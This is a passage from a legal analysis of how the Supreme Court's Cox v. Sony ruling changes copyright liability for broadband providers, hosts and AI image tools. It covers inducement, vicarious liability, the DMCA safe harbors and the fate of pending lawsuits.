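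Inducement is a more realistic claim, but ordinary marketing does not seem enough to prove it. The labels pointed out that Cox advertised its connection speeds by how quickly a customer could download songs. But people can download songs lawfully, and the Supreme Court saw no evidence that Cox had promoted infringement. Grande's lawyers argue that a provider does not have to show that it discouraged infringement, because the copyright owner must prove specific acts of encouragement. In their view, a provider's warnings matter only as evidence against an inducement claim.

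Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) still advises companies to maintain reasonable measures against infringement, which can defeat a claim about intent even if they don't meet the safe harbor's conditions. Cox's policy defeated such a claim without meeting those conditions. A provider worried about inducement claims can therefore get some protection from a cheap policy that would never qualify for the safe harbor. Qualifying might protect it further, since the Ninth Circuit left open the possibility in *Fung* that a company could induce infringement and still owe no damages.

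### Vicarious liability and the flat monthly fee

Vicarious liability is the most serious remaining claim because it requires no intent and Cox did not change it. It has two elements, direct profit from the infringement and the right and ability to supervise the infringer. These grew out of employers' liability for their employees, and courts later applied them to similar relationships. In 2016, for example, the Third Circuit held a seller of nutritional supplements vicariously liable for its distributors' use of copyrighted photographs in advertisements, because the company could control the distributors and stood to sell more supplements.

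The trial judge in Cox upheld the jury's finding of vicarious liability because Cox had retained infringing customers to keep collecting their fees. In *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications* (2024), a three-judge Fourth Circuit panel unanimously disagreed, reasoning that Cox's concern about fees showed only that it profited from selling internet access. Cox would lose the monthly fee if it closed a customer's account, but not if the customer stopped infringing and kept the account.

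Charging a flat fee does not always protect a provider from vicarious liability. Courts have looked for a causal link between the infringement and the defendant's income, which can exist if infringement draws customers or persuades them to pay more. Napster's growing supply of pirated music attracted users, and the company's future revenue depended on having more of them. AOL, by contrast, was not vicariously liable for infringement on an online forum that its subscribers could reach, because there was no evidence that customers had joined AOL for the infringing material or left when it was no longer available.

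The labels offered two kinds of evidence that infringement had increased Cox's income, starting with the volume of infringement. Roughly 13% of the traffic on Cox's network came from peer-to-peer file sharing, and according to the labels' evidence, over 99% of that was infringing. They argued that the ability to infringe must have drawn customers. The judges replied that people need the internet for countless reasons. Nobody had identified a customer who bought internet access in order to infringe these songs, or who picked Cox over a competitor because it was lenient.

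The 13% figure also measures data rather than customers. A few people exchanging very large files could produce that much traffic while paying a much smaller share of Cox's fees.

The second kind of evidence was price. Cox charged more for faster connections, and home subscribers with 20 or more notices paid more per month, on average, than those with only one or two. The labels inferred that heavy infringers paid extra to infringe. But their own expert testified that lawful streaming and video games also use a lot of data, and did not claim to know why any customer had chosen a more expensive plan. The judges added that some households may need fast connections because many people live there. A large household would also probably attract more notices, so its size could explain both the notices and the higher bill.

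Cox's claim that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement would also help it here, if it were true. Customers who stopped infringing but kept paying the same fees cannot have been paying mainly for the chance to infringe.

The judges found that Cox did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement, so they did not decide whether it could supervise those subscribers. Cox's contracts banned infringement and it could close accounts, but it could not direct what anyone did online. A copyright owner with better evidence of profit would still have to prove that the provider could supervise its subscribers.

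### Why other courts could disagree

In their petition to the Supreme Court, which Ochoa quotes, the labels asked whether it is enough that a defendant "expects commercial gain from the enterprise in which infringement occurs". The Court denied the petition on June 30, 2025, and its docket for *Sony Music Entertainment, et al., Petitioners v. Cox Communications, Inc., et al* (2024) gives no reasons. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so the flat-fee ruling binds only the federal courts in the Fourth Circuit, which runs from Maryland to South Carolina.

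The labels have some support for their broader test. Ochoa also quotes a 1976 House committee report on infringing performances, which said that a vicarious infringer must expect to make money from the business and to benefit, directly or indirectly, from the infringement. An indirect benefit is easier to prove than a direct one, but even under that test the defendant must benefit from the infringement, not just from the business around it. The Supreme Court's definition in Grokster is stricter and requires a defendant to profit "directly" from the infringement.

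The labels' test would also make the profit requirement almost meaningless. Every landlord expects commercial gain from renting out houses, including those where tenants infringe. Only the supervision requirement would then protect the landlord, although courts have always given the fixed rent as a second reason that landlords aren't liable.

Other judges may well find the Fourth Circuit persuasive, but that would not necessarily spare a provider a long lawsuit. The labels lost on the evidence from a twelve-day trial, but a judge asked to dismiss a case at the start must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. In the swap meet case, the allegation that counterfeit recordings drew customers was enough for the claim to proceed.

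The evidence could change as well. Strachan, in *Now That's What I Call…Justice?*, writes that people choose an internet provider for its price and speed, which is probably true of most customers. But if one broadband company became known for ignoring notices, and people disconnected by stricter companies signed up for that reason, a copyright owner would have evidence, missing in Cox, that the company's tolerance of infringement drew customers.

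Even if leniency toward infringers draws customers, section 512(a) protects a qualifying provider from damages for vicarious infringement, since it doesn't have the condition about direct profit that hosts must meet. But the lenient company would have no reasonable policy against repeat infringers, so it would not qualify. A company with a strict policy could qualify, but it would attract few of these customers.

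For an ordinary provider, the safe harbor is therefore insurance against a small risk. Suppose that losing a vicarious liability case would cost $46.8 million, the amount a jury awarded against Grande for contributory infringement in 2022. Ignoring legal fees, an automated policy costing $200,000 a year would pay for itself if it prevented such a loss more than once in 234 years. A policy costing $2 million a year would have to prevent one about every 23 years. A provider in Virginia, where the flat-fee ruling applies, has less reason to pay for either policy than one in a state whose appeals court has not decided the question.

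### Copies made in transit

Section 512(a) protects a qualifying access provider from the claim that the brief copies its equipment makes are direct infringement. Without that protection, a provider that lost on such a claim could owe statutory damages for every pirated work that crossed its network. Its flat fee would be irrelevant, and its innocence could reduce the award but not defeat the claim.

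A direct infringement claim is unlikely to succeed even against a provider that does not qualify for the safe harbor. The court in Netcom rejected a similar claim before the safe harbor existed. The labels did not accuse Cox of direct infringement, even though Cox had no safe harbor. They had good reason to do so if they thought a court would accept the argument, because they would not have had to prove what Cox knew. For direct infringement claims, section 512(a) mostly gives providers certainty about protection they would probably have anyway.

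### Court orders against a qualifying provider

Section 502 of the Copyright Act lets a court issue an injunction against infringement "on such terms as it may deem reasonable". A court that held an access provider vicariously liable might order it to act on every notice or disconnect any customer after a fixed number of complaints.

Section 512(j) rules out such general orders against an access provider that qualifies for the safe harbor. The court can order the provider only to close specified accounts of identified infringers or to take reasonable steps to block an identified foreign site, not to filter its traffic or block a site in the United States.

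Before issuing even a permitted order, the judge must consider the burden on the provider, including the combined burden of other such orders, and the harm to the copyright owner without it. The judge must also consider whether the order would be feasible and effective without interfering with access to lawful material elsewhere, and whether a less burdensome measure would work as well. The provider must get notice and a chance to appear, unless the order preserves evidence or has no material effect on its network. For a company with six million customers, it could matter a great deal whether a judge can order it to close ten named accounts or to run a disconnection program for everyone.

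But this protection, too, matters only if the copyright owner has a valid claim. Before Cox, a provider that knowingly served an infringer could be contributorily liable. The safe harbor could protect it from damages, but a court could still order it to close the infringer's account. After Cox, the same provider has not infringed, so the owner has no contributory claim to support such an order. The ruling gives such a provider more protection than the safe harbor did.

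Section 512(j) limits the orders that courts can issue under section 502. It does not make a provider liable for infringement that the law does not otherwise attribute to it. A copyright owner might reply that Congress would not have listed the orders available against providers that owe no damages unless it expected courts to issue some. That is true, and courts can still issue them when a provider is liable for inducement or vicarious infringement and the safe harbor protects it only from damages.

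### What happened to the pending lawsuits

When the Supreme Court ruled, copyright owners were suing several other access providers over customers' file sharing. The table combines two reports, Music Business Worldwide's *After Cox ruling, record labels offer to walk away from Grande piracy* and Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels’ ‘Last’ Piracy Liability Lawsuit*.

| Provider | Plaintiffs | Outcome by early September 2026 |
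|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Major record labels | Labels dropped the case in April |
| Altice | Major record labels | Labels dropped the case in April |
| RCN | Film companies | Film companies dropped the case in April |
| WideOpenWest | Film companies | Case ended about a month after the film companies' case against RCN |
| Grande | Major record labels | Supreme Court vacated the judgment on April 6; labels offered to drop the case, but it remained open |
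| RCN | Major record labels | Pending; RCN asked the judge to dismiss it around September 1 |

The labels dropped the Verizon and Altice cases with prejudice, so they cannot bring the same claims again, and each side paid its own costs. TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Drop Piracy Lawsuits Against Altice and Verizon* called this the most concrete sign yet that the labels saw the new law as unfavorable to such cases. Another provider, Frontier, had settled with the labels on undisclosed terms less than a year before the ruling. Frontier had faced hundreds of millions of dollars in potential damages, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Labels settle copyright suit with Frontier Communications after years-long battle*.

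Grande, a Texas provider, had been in the situation most like Cox's. The labels sued it in 2017, and a jury found that it had willfully contributed to the infringement of 1,403 recordings. Stanford's summary of the appeal, *UMG Recordings v. Grande Communications Networks, LLC* (2024), reports evidence that Grande received over 1.3 million notices and took no action against repeat infringers. Grande says it sent warnings, suspended service and closed accounts. The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in October 2024 but ordered a new trial on damages.

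In *Grande Communications Networks, LLC v. UMG Recordings, Incorporated, et al* (2026), the Supreme Court sent the case back to the Fifth Circuit without declaring that Grande had won. On July 29, the labels told the Fifth Circuit in *Appellees/Cross-Appellants’ Supplemental Letter Brief* (Amstutz, 2026) that they would not litigate the merits any further. They had offered to drop the case with prejudice if each side paid its own costs, but Grande refused.

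Grande wants a judgment in its favor, partly to recover the cost of a bond guaranteeing the $46.8 million award during its appeal. It puts the premiums at roughly $4 million, as much as the automated policy in the earlier example would cost over 20 years. The labels reply that Grande has never documented the figure and that it waited more than nine months after the Fifth Circuit threw out the award to ask to end the bond.

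Neither Grande nor the labels mentioned section 512 in the letters they filed on July 29. They argued about inducement, tailoring and who should pay for the bond. The other cases, except the labels' case against RCN, ended soon after Cox. The safe harbor was the same in May 2026 as it had been in February, so the obvious explanation is the change in contributory liability. Corwin is right that section 512(a) no longer does anything useful against claims based on a provider's knowledge.

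The outcomes are weaker evidence about the other claims, because dropped cases produce no rulings. Copyright owners had also accused internet providers of vicarious infringement, and may have abandoned those claims because they expected to lose. They may equally have thought the claims were not worth the expense on their own, or feared that a second appeals court would adopt the flat-fee rule. The Grande case is also weak evidence about inducement. The labels' lawyer had told the jury that the labels did not need to prove it, and Grande argues that it is too late for them to try. A copyright owner who alleged inducement from the start would not face that argument.

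These cases also don't show how often the safe harbor prevents lawsuits. Copyright owners had good reason to sue providers whose policies looked weak and to leave alone those that could easily prove they qualified. Any careful provider that avoided a lawsuit because of the safe harbor would not appear in the table.

RCN's motion could produce one of the missing rulings. In 2020, a federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss the labels' complaint, which includes a vicarious liability claim. RCN has now asked the judge to reconsider and adopt the Fourth Circuit's view of flat fees. New Jersey is in the Third Circuit, so the judge is free to disagree. The labels had not responded when Van der Sar reported on the motion.

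The case has been stuck for years in a dispute over RCN's internal DMCA records. In May 2022, a magistrate judge postponed the questioning of witnesses until the two sides resolved their disputes over documents, and they have since filed at least 20 letters about those disputes. If RCN wins its motion, it will escape liability and the court will not have to decide how well it handled repeat infringers.

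## What the safe harbor still does for hosts and other platforms

Hosts face a greater risk of direct and vicarious liability than access providers do, so Corwin's claim that the safe harbor has no effect is weakest for them. A host stores infringing files on its own servers and sends them to anyone who asks, so a copyright owner can accuse the host itself of copying, displaying or performing the work. Many hosts also sell advertising and earn more when a pirated video attracts more viewers, which can support a claim of vicarious liability. Neither direct nor vicarious liability requires intent, so the rule in Cox is no defense to either.

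Section 512(c) is especially valuable for the time before a host learns of an infringement. Suppose a user uploads a pirated film to a video site on Monday. The copyright owner sends a notice on Friday, and the site removes the film within an hour. If a court treats the site as having performed the film, the site infringed from Monday to Friday without knowing it. The owner could still claim statutory damages for that period, normally at least $750, or at least $200 if the site proves it had no reason to know it was infringing. If the site qualifies for the safe harbor, it owes nothing for those four days.

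### Direct claims and the host's own conduct

Ochoa expects hosts to face direct claims because of the Ninth Circuit's "server" test. Under that test, a company displays an image if it stores the image on its own computers and sends it to viewers, but not if it only links to an image on someone else's computer. Hosts are therefore more exposed to direct claims than search engines are.

But courts also require the defendant to have done something that caused the infringement, which lawyers call volitional conduct. Running a system that automatically stores whatever users upload may not be enough. In CoStar v. LoopNet (2004), the copyright owner argued that the safe harbors had made this requirement unnecessary. According to the copyright blog Copyhype, the Fourth Circuit disagreed and held that direct infringement requires "conduct by a person who causes in some meaningful way an infringement".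 A host without a safe harbor can therefore still defeat a direct infringement claim.

Trial courts have disagreed since Cox about whether ignoring a notice counts as such conduct.

| Case | Federal court and date (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grecco v. Twitter | Central District of California, March 31 | Direct, contributory and vicarious claims went forward for 73 of 111 photographs |
| Art Records v. YouTube | Northern District of California, June 9 | Judge rejected the argument that refusing takedown requests was volitional conduct |
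| Barnes v. Sanchez | Northern District of California, July 2 | YouTube defeated all three kinds of claim |
| Lee v. SBS | Central District of California, July 9 | eBay defeated contributory and vicarious claims |
| Lee v. SBS | Central District of California, August 5 | YouTube defeated all three kinds of claim |
| DISH v. Virtual Systems | Western District of Washington, fall | A $41.85 million default judgment stood |

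In the first case, the photographer Michael Grecco's company alleged that Twitter, now called X, had ignored takedown notices for all 111 photographs. Twitter replied that its users had posted them. The judge held that leaving the photographs up after the notices was Twitter's own choice, so Grecco's company had properly alleged an "active display" by Twitter. She distinguished an earlier Ninth Circuit case, VHT v. Zillow, because the website there had acted on the notice it received. She also ruled that Grecco's company had sued too late over 38 of the photographs.

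In *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) thinks the direct infringement ruling is wrong and that the Ninth Circuit could reverse it. He points out that it lets a copyright owner avoid Cox, since a direct claim needs no proof of intent. The judge's theory of direct infringement is close to the knowledge test that the Supreme Court had rejected six days earlier, even if, as a defender of the ruling could say, a host makes a decision about a particular picture once it has read a notice. Twitter's servers displayed the picture the same way before and after the notice, and only Twitter's knowledge had changed.

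If appeals courts accepted this theory, a host that ignored a valid notice would usually be infringing. The safe harbor would not protect that host, because it would have failed the takedown condition. Takedown would therefore work much like a duty for hosts, even though section 512 would still make it only a condition of the safe harbor.

YouTube's victories suggest the opposite, though they are weak evidence. In Barnes v. Sanchez, the plaintiff sued over 15 videos that narrated chapters of his book, *Drug Lords of Oakland*. According to Goldman's *YouTube Exits Copyright Lawsuit Over YouTubers' Videos*, the judge dismissed the direct claim against YouTube because the plaintiff had not alleged that YouTube controlled or actively took part in the infringement. YouTube won without using the safe harbor. But neither this plaintiff nor the one in Lee v. SBS had a lawyer. A music company with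 experienced lawyers might have alleged more about how YouTube selects and promotes videos.

The safe harbor also probably excludes material that a platform chose itself, because subsection (c) protects storage "at the direction of a user". Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al v Meta Platforms Inc et al* (2026) describes a music company's suit over songs in the libraries that Meta provides for its users' posts. The court let a direct infringement claim proceed because storing the songs there without permission could count as copying them. Platforms with such libraries need licenses for the songs whatever happens to section 512.

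### The puzzle of control

A host loses the safe harbor if it profits directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. If that condition were identical to the test for vicarious liability, every vicariously liable host would fail it, and section 512(c) could never defeat a vicarious claim. Corwin would then be right about vicarious claims against hosts.

Two federal appeals courts avoided this result by requiring more control under the statute than vicarious liability usually requires. In Viacom v. YouTube (2012), the Second Circuit, based in New York, held that control under section 512(c) means "something more" than the ability to remove or block access to material. The Ninth Circuit agreed in UMG Recordings v. Shelter Capital Partners (2013), Universal Music's suit against the video site Veoh and its investors.

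Ochoa explains that the safe harbor requires hosts to remove infringing material once they know about it. If the power to remove it counted as control, he argues, a host could not meet this requirement without failing the condition on control. He slightly overstates the problem, because a host that earned nothing from the infringement would still qualify. But a site that made money from pirated videos would need the power to remove them to keep the safe harbor, and would lose the safe harbor for having that power.

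The Second Circuit gave two examples of what "something more" might be. One company gave the websites in its network detailed instructions about layout, appearance and content, and the other induced infringement. The Ninth Circuit asked whether a host had substantial influence over its users' activities, and found that Veoh did not. Veoh kept its safe harbor, but it had gone bankrupt before the ruling.

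Under these decisions, a host can meet the test for vicarious liability and still qualify for the safe harbor. Ochoa writes that most courts treat the ability to end a user's access as enough control for vicarious liability. Suppose a video site can delete any file and close any account, and sells advertising beside pirated films that attract viewers. A court could hold the site vicariously liable for those films. If the site does not otherwise direct what users upload, it can still qualify for the safe harbor and owe no damages.

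Any court that requires more control for vicarious liability narrows this gap. In Lee v. SBS, the owner of some music copyrights complained that eBay sellers were offering karaoke machines containing the songs. According to Goldman's *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, the judge held that eBay's ability to remove the listings did not establish the "practical ability" to stop the infringement. On that view, eBay would defeat vicarious claims without a safe harbor.

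In Grecco v. Twitter, a different judge of the same court found that the power to remove the photographs was sufficient. She also accepted a bare allegation that they had increased Twitter's traffic and revenue. The judge in Barnes v. Sanchez instead required an allegation that people had come to YouTube "specifically because of the availability of the infringing material". A host in California cannot yet know which approach a judge will take, so it has good reason to keep the safe harbor.

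Goldman's April 7 post also covers a case that Grecco's company brought against TikTok over 22 photographs. The judge ruled in March 2025, a year before Cox, so the decision doesn't show how courts are applying the new rule. The company admitted that it had not properly set out a direct claim. The judge dismissed the vicarious and contributory claims because the complaint lacked details about the takedown notices, such as their dates or how they identified the infringing material.

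Goldman objects that a vicarious claim should not depend on notices, since vicarious liability traditionally requires no knowledge. If other judges made the same mistake, hosts would be safer from vicarious claims before receiving a notice, and the safe harbor would matter less during that time. Hosts cannot count on this, because the traditional rule is still the law.

### Whether ignored notices can prove intent

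Hosts may also still face some contributory claims after Cox v. Sony. Unlike the notices sent to Cox, a notice to a host identifies a particular file, which the host can remove without affecting anything else. A copyright owner could argue that if the host leaves the file up, it must want people to use it.

Ochoa thinks the majority's rule, taken literally, defeats this argument. Cotropia and Gibson think the ruling encourages hosts to argue that they lacked intent even after a specific notice, but they describe the result as uncertain. They also suggest that search engines may no longer be liable for knowingly linking to infringing material. In that case, they write, the safe harbor for search engines may have solved a problem that "never quite existed".

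The record industry's trade association interprets Cox more narrowly. According to Complete Music Update (2026), it says the ruling should matter only to internet providers that do not themselves "copy, host, distribute or publish infringing material". The facts of Cox support this distinction, but the majority stated its rule for any "provider of a service". Sotomayor's approach, which only two justices adopted, would suit the record industry better because a host may know exactly which account posted a file.

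The literal reading is probably right when the only evidence is that a host ignored notices. A host might ignore them because it has too few staff or distrusts the senders. But ignored notices, like the missing filters in Grokster, could add to the evidence against a host that had also tried to attract pirates.

The judge in Grecco v. Twitter accepted part of this reasoning. She held that failing to remove the photographs did not show "an objective to promote" infringement, which ruled out inducement. But she let a contributory claim proceed under the old test of knowledge and material contribution. In a footnote, she distinguished Cox because Twitter had received detailed notices and taken no action, and because Grecco's company called the infringement willful.

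Goldman suspects that she had written most of the opinion before the Supreme Court ruled. He notes that the music companies had sent Cox many notices too, and suggests that she may have been trying to distinguish hosting from internet access without saying so. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) offers a better distinction, which is that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, whereas Twitter had allegedly done nothing. But Thomas cited Cox's efforts as evidence that it had not induced infringement, and did not require every provider to make such efforts. The firm also says that the Cox decision does not protect willful blindness to specific infringement. That seems wrong, because willful blindness only takes the place of knowledge, and knowledge is no longer enough for liability.

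In the eBay case, the judge applied Cox more directly. The plaintiff complained that eBay took down listings after his notices but did not stop sellers from posting new ones. The judge held that knowingly allowing infringing listings to remain was not inducement, and that the plaintiff had not alleged that eBay lacked substantial lawful uses. Goldman thinks eBay would probably also have won under the old law or section 512(c), but perhaps later and at much greater cost.

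#### X and the music publishers

A larger case in Tennessee might have settled more of this. Seventeen music publishers sued X in 2023 for more than $250 million over nearly 1,700 copyrights, complaining that users posted videos containing their songs. In March 2024, Judge Aleta Trauger dismissed the direct and vicarious claims. She kept part of the contributory claim, which Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. X Corp* (2024) says rested on allegations that X disciplined its verified users and serial infringers unequally.

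After Cox, X Corp. (2026) asked the judge to dismiss the rest of the case because the Supreme Court's decision "forecloses" the publishers' theory. The publishers argued that X had induced infringement. Complete Music Update's *As the music publishers drop their big copyright lawsuit against X* (2026) reports that they quoted X's owner, Elon Musk, calling the DMCA a "plague on humanity". Musk had said this about "overzealous" use of the DMCA. Even the shortened quotation would be weak evidence of inducement, since a person can dislike a law without encouraging anyone to infringe.

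Trauger never ruled on the motion. On July 16, 2026, the two sides asked her to dismiss the case with prejudice (Brittain, 2026, *Musk’s X, Major Labels End Dispute Over Music on Social-Media Platform*). X also dropped its Texas antitrust suit against the publishers. Neither side disclosed terms.

The safe harbor can still be useful to a platform that wins in one court, because a platform with users across the country cannot choose where every copyright owner will sue. Complete Music Update asks why a social media company should bother with the safe harbor if nobody can hold it liable anyway. That question might be reasonable for X in Tennessee, where it had already defeated the direct and vicarious claims, but another judge in California had let both kinds of claim proceed against X.

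### A judgment that survived Cox

Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian hosting company, tried to use Cox to escape a judgment already entered against it. DISH Network, an American pay-TV company, had sued it in October 2024 because pirate television services were streaming DISH's programs from Virtual Systems' servers. Virtual Systems had advertised "DMCA Ignored" hosting. According to Piracy Monitor's *$41M judgment against Virtual Systems, which boasted “We ignore DMCA takedown notices”*, the court found that the company and its owner had received at least 512 valid notices and done nothing about them.

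Neither defendant answered the complaint. In November 2025, Judge Barbara Rothstein entered a default judgment for $41.85 million, for which the owner is also personally liable. Bloomberg Law's *Dish Gets $42 Million Default Win in Ukraine Server Piracy Case* (2025) reports that she awarded the maximum of $150,000 per work, so the total corresponds to 279 works.

The defendants appealed too late, and in April 2026 they asked Rothstein to set the judgment aside. Van der Sar reports in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment* that she refused that fall. The defendants had waited more than five months without explanation, and a later change in the law does not normally reopen a final judgment. Cox would not have changed the result anyway. The Supreme Court "did not review or alter vicarious liability", she wrote, so the judgment still had independent support.

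This shows that a host can owe a large sum for vicarious infringement after Cox. It is weaker evidence that DISH would have won a contested case, because a court normally accepts a complaint's factual allegations when the defendant does not respond. The defendants later argued that their only American servers, in Seattle, had never held the infringing material. DISH disputed this, and Rothstein replied that the defendants could have made the argument by appearing in time.

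Another foreign host, the British company Innetra, got a better result by appearing in court. DISH had sued it for $25 million on similar grounds, but a court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, so Innetra needed neither Cox nor the safe harbor. TorrentFreak's *Court Dismisses DISH’s $25 Million IPTV Piracy Lawsuit Against UK Hosting Provider* notes that DISH may refile the case.

Virtual Systems could not have used section 512(c), because it ignored the notices. Its "DMCA Ignored" advertising might also have made it liable for inducement under the majority's rule, because that promise would appeal to pirates. The company denies having had a policy of ignoring notices and says that American takedown procedures do not automatically apply to servers abroad.

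### Midjourney and other AI tools

Companies that do not host users' files in the ordinary way have also invoked Cox. Midjourney runs an AI system that makes images from users' written descriptions. Disney and Universal sued it in June 2025 for direct and secondary infringement. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) describes the complaint, whose examples include a user asking for a movie screenshot of the Star Wars character Chewbacca. Warner Bros. later brought a similar suit, and the court combined the two cases.

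In July 2026, Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim, arguing that a service is not liable merely because some people misuse it and that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement (MLex, *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026). The studios replied that their complaints contain many allegations of intent and that the motion did not address their vicarious theory (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026).

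PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) listed the motion as still pending on October 17. Even if Midjourney wins the motion, the direct claims will continue. On September 29, a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers and experts a copy of all the images and videos it used to train its models.

Midjourney says that it cannot actively police tens of millions of users and relies on notices from copyright owners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. Relying on notices resembles what a host does to keep its safe harbor. But section 512(c) covers infringement that results from storing material at a user's direction, and the studios object to Midjourney making pictures from users' descriptions. The safe harbor probably does not cover that claim, even if it covers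 a gallery in which users save their own uploads.

Two other rulings suggest that such companies cannot rely on Cox just by calling themselves general services. In May 2026, a judge in the Central District of California let the studios' direct and secondary claims against MiniMax proceed. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that the studios allege the company's Hailuo AI program generates near-perfect likenesses of their characters. MiniMax had marketed Hailuo as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket", which may help the studios prove inducement.

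The other ruling, in Nazemian v. NVIDIA, came from the Northern District of California on May 5. Authors accused NVIDIA of giving customers scripts, or small programs, that downloaded and prepared a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA pointed to the many lawful uses of the larger software toolkit. As Frankfurt Kurnit explains, the judge considered the scripts separately and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. He had to assume that the authors' allegations were true, so NVIDIA may still win. But the ruling somewhat supports Corwin's warning about features that facilitate infringement, because a plaintiff may be able to sue over one feature of an otherwise lawful service.

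### Three hosts with the same pirated films

How much a host needs section 512(c) depends mainly on how it makes money and what it does with notices. Suppose users upload the same 200 pirated films to three hypothetical hosts, and the copyright owner sends each host a valid notice for every film.

The first host is a storage service that charges every customer $10 a month and removes files promptly after a notice. The second is a video site that shows ads and also removes films promptly. The third charges for server space, advertises that it ignores notices, and leaves every film online.

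| | Paid storage service | Advertising-funded video site | Host that advertises ignoring notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct claim | Weak if its system only stores and sends files automatically | Uncertain, and stronger if the site selects or promotes films | Uncertain, but stronger in a court that follows Grecco |
| Contributory claim | Fails under Cox | Fails under Cox | Strong, because the advertising may be inducement |
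| Vicarious claim | Weak, since the fee stays the same | Serious, if the films attract viewers | Serious, if the advertising attracts paying pirates |
| Safe harbor | Probably available | Available if the site meets the conditions and does not steer uploads | Unavailable |

Statutory damages for 200 films would normally be between $150,000 and $6 million, or up to $30 million if the infringement was willful. Suppose handling the notices costs each host $10,000, ignoring the cost of a repeat-infringer policy and the other conditions. If the video site would have a 20% chance of being held liable without the safe harbor, its expected damages would be $30,000 at the minimum award and $1.2 million at the ordinary maximum, so it should clearly handle the notices.

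The storage service has a harder choice. With a 1% chance of liability, its expected damages are $1,500 at the minimum and $60,000 at the ordinary maximum. It would save money by ignoring the notices if it could count on a minimum award, but it can't. Ignoring them would also make liability more likely in a court that agreed with the ruling against Twitter.

The third host faces the greatest risk from a lawsuit and has no safe harbor. At the rate in the DISH case, it would owe the full $30 million. Spending $10,000 to remove the films would not fix this if its advertising had already induced the infringement, because a court could find that it had "something more" than the ordinary power to remove files. To have a realistic chance of protection for future uploads, it would have to remove films, stop advertising to pirates, and start closing repeat infringers' accounts.

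## What providers do without a duty, and what Congress could require

Hosts still have legal reasons to act on infringement notices, because the safe harbor protects them from direct and vicarious claims. An ordinary broadband company has far fewer such reasons. According to the Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument, Justice Barrett asked Cox's lawyer, Rosenkranz, "why would you bother to send out any notices in the future" if Cox won. He replied that Cox was "a good corporate citizen" and already did "all sorts of things that the law does not require us to do".

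### How far good citizenship goes

Rosenkranz had some evidence for this. Cox's "abuse team", which handled copyright notices, also dealt with phishing, fraud and hacking, and it received 5.7 million notices of all kinds in the period at issue. He told Barrett that Cox had no legal duty to act on those other abuses.

A provider has its own reasons to stop hackers and fraudsters, who can harm its network and its other customers. A subscriber who shares songs usually harms neither and pays the bill every month. When Justice Alito asked about money, Rosenkranz agreed that Cox had an incentive, "like any business does, to keep our customers".

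Other providers once cooperated with copyright owners through a voluntary agreement, the Copyright Alert System. Cox did not join, but later argued that its own policy was similar. According to TorrentFreak's *Cox Maintains That $1 Billion in Piracy Damages is Excessive*, Cox pointed out that the agreement also cleared a customer's record after a period without notices, and required nothing for business customers. Cox believed it could have escaped liability by joining. If Cox was right, the providers that joined had a legal reason to cooperate, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what a provider would do without one.

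#### The 98% figure

Rosenkranz also claimed that Cox's program "stopped infringement by 98 percent of the people who were accused". He called this undisputed, along with the hundreds of warnings Cox sent each day and its 67,000 account suspensions. But the record companies said that Cox "took no meaningful steps to stop infringement", in a statement reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Labels push back against government support for Cox Communications*.

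The 98% figure comes from Cox, which could not have observed it directly. Rosenkranz told the justices that what customers do online "is invisible to us in real time". At best, Cox could tell that copyright owners had stopped complaining about an account. The customer might have stopped infringing, but might also have hidden the connection's address or switched to another provider. Cox also deleted Rightscorp's notices unread and capped the number it accepted from other senders, so complaints about some accounts may have appeared to stop only because Cox did not count every notice.

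Many customers also seem not to have stopped quickly, given the number of suspensions. Under the thirteen-step policy, Cox did not restrict an account until after the eighth notice. It may have suspended some accounts several times, but 67,000 suspensions still mean that thousands of accounts had at least eight notices against them. The 98% could include customers who stopped only after that many notices and a suspension.

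Rosenkranz also made a comparison that does not depend on counting notices. He said infringement made up 21% of the traffic on other providers' networks, and that Cox's share was two-thirds of that, or about 14%. This is only modest evidence that the program helped, because Cox's customers may already have differed from those of other providers. The 14% figure also means that a great deal of infringement continued, perhaps much of it by people nobody had accused.

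Cox built the program when it could be sued for keeping infringers online. Even if the program worked as well as Cox claimed, its success would not show that the company will keep paying for it now.

### What has happened since the ruling

Sotomayor warned that Cox was now "free to abandon its current policy of responding to copyright infringement" (quoted in Corwin's CircleID article). Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Cox or any other provider has done so. A company that relaxed its policy would have little reason to announce it, because the announcement could attract infringers and become evidence of inducement. The public learned from lawsuits what Cox did with the notices it received, and most of the suits against other access providers have ended.

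In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could hold oversight proceedings to find out whether providers were responding to Cox by abandoning the DMCA's requirements. The prospect of oversight gives providers a political reason to keep their programs, since a visible collapse in enforcement would help the case for a new law. They also have the legal reason Morgan Lewis gave, that such programs help rebut a claim of intent. A cheap system of automatic warnings would serve both purposes without requiring a provider to close a paying customer's account.

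Takedowns by hosts and search engines are a separate matter. Corwin writes that Google alone processed more than 3.5 billion DMCA takedown notices in 2025 and removed about 10 million pieces of content a day. Spread over a year, 3.5 billion is about 9.6 million a day, nearly the same as his figure for pieces of content, so he is probably counting individual items, such as web addresses, rather than notices. One notice can list many items, so the number of notices was probably much smaller.

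The figure is also from the year before the ruling, so it cannot show how the ruling affected takedowns. But takedown at this scale must be largely automatic. A company that has already built such a system saves little by ignoring one more request, and would risk losing its safe harbor. A sudden drop in takedowns is therefore unlikely, whatever broadband companies do about their subscribers.

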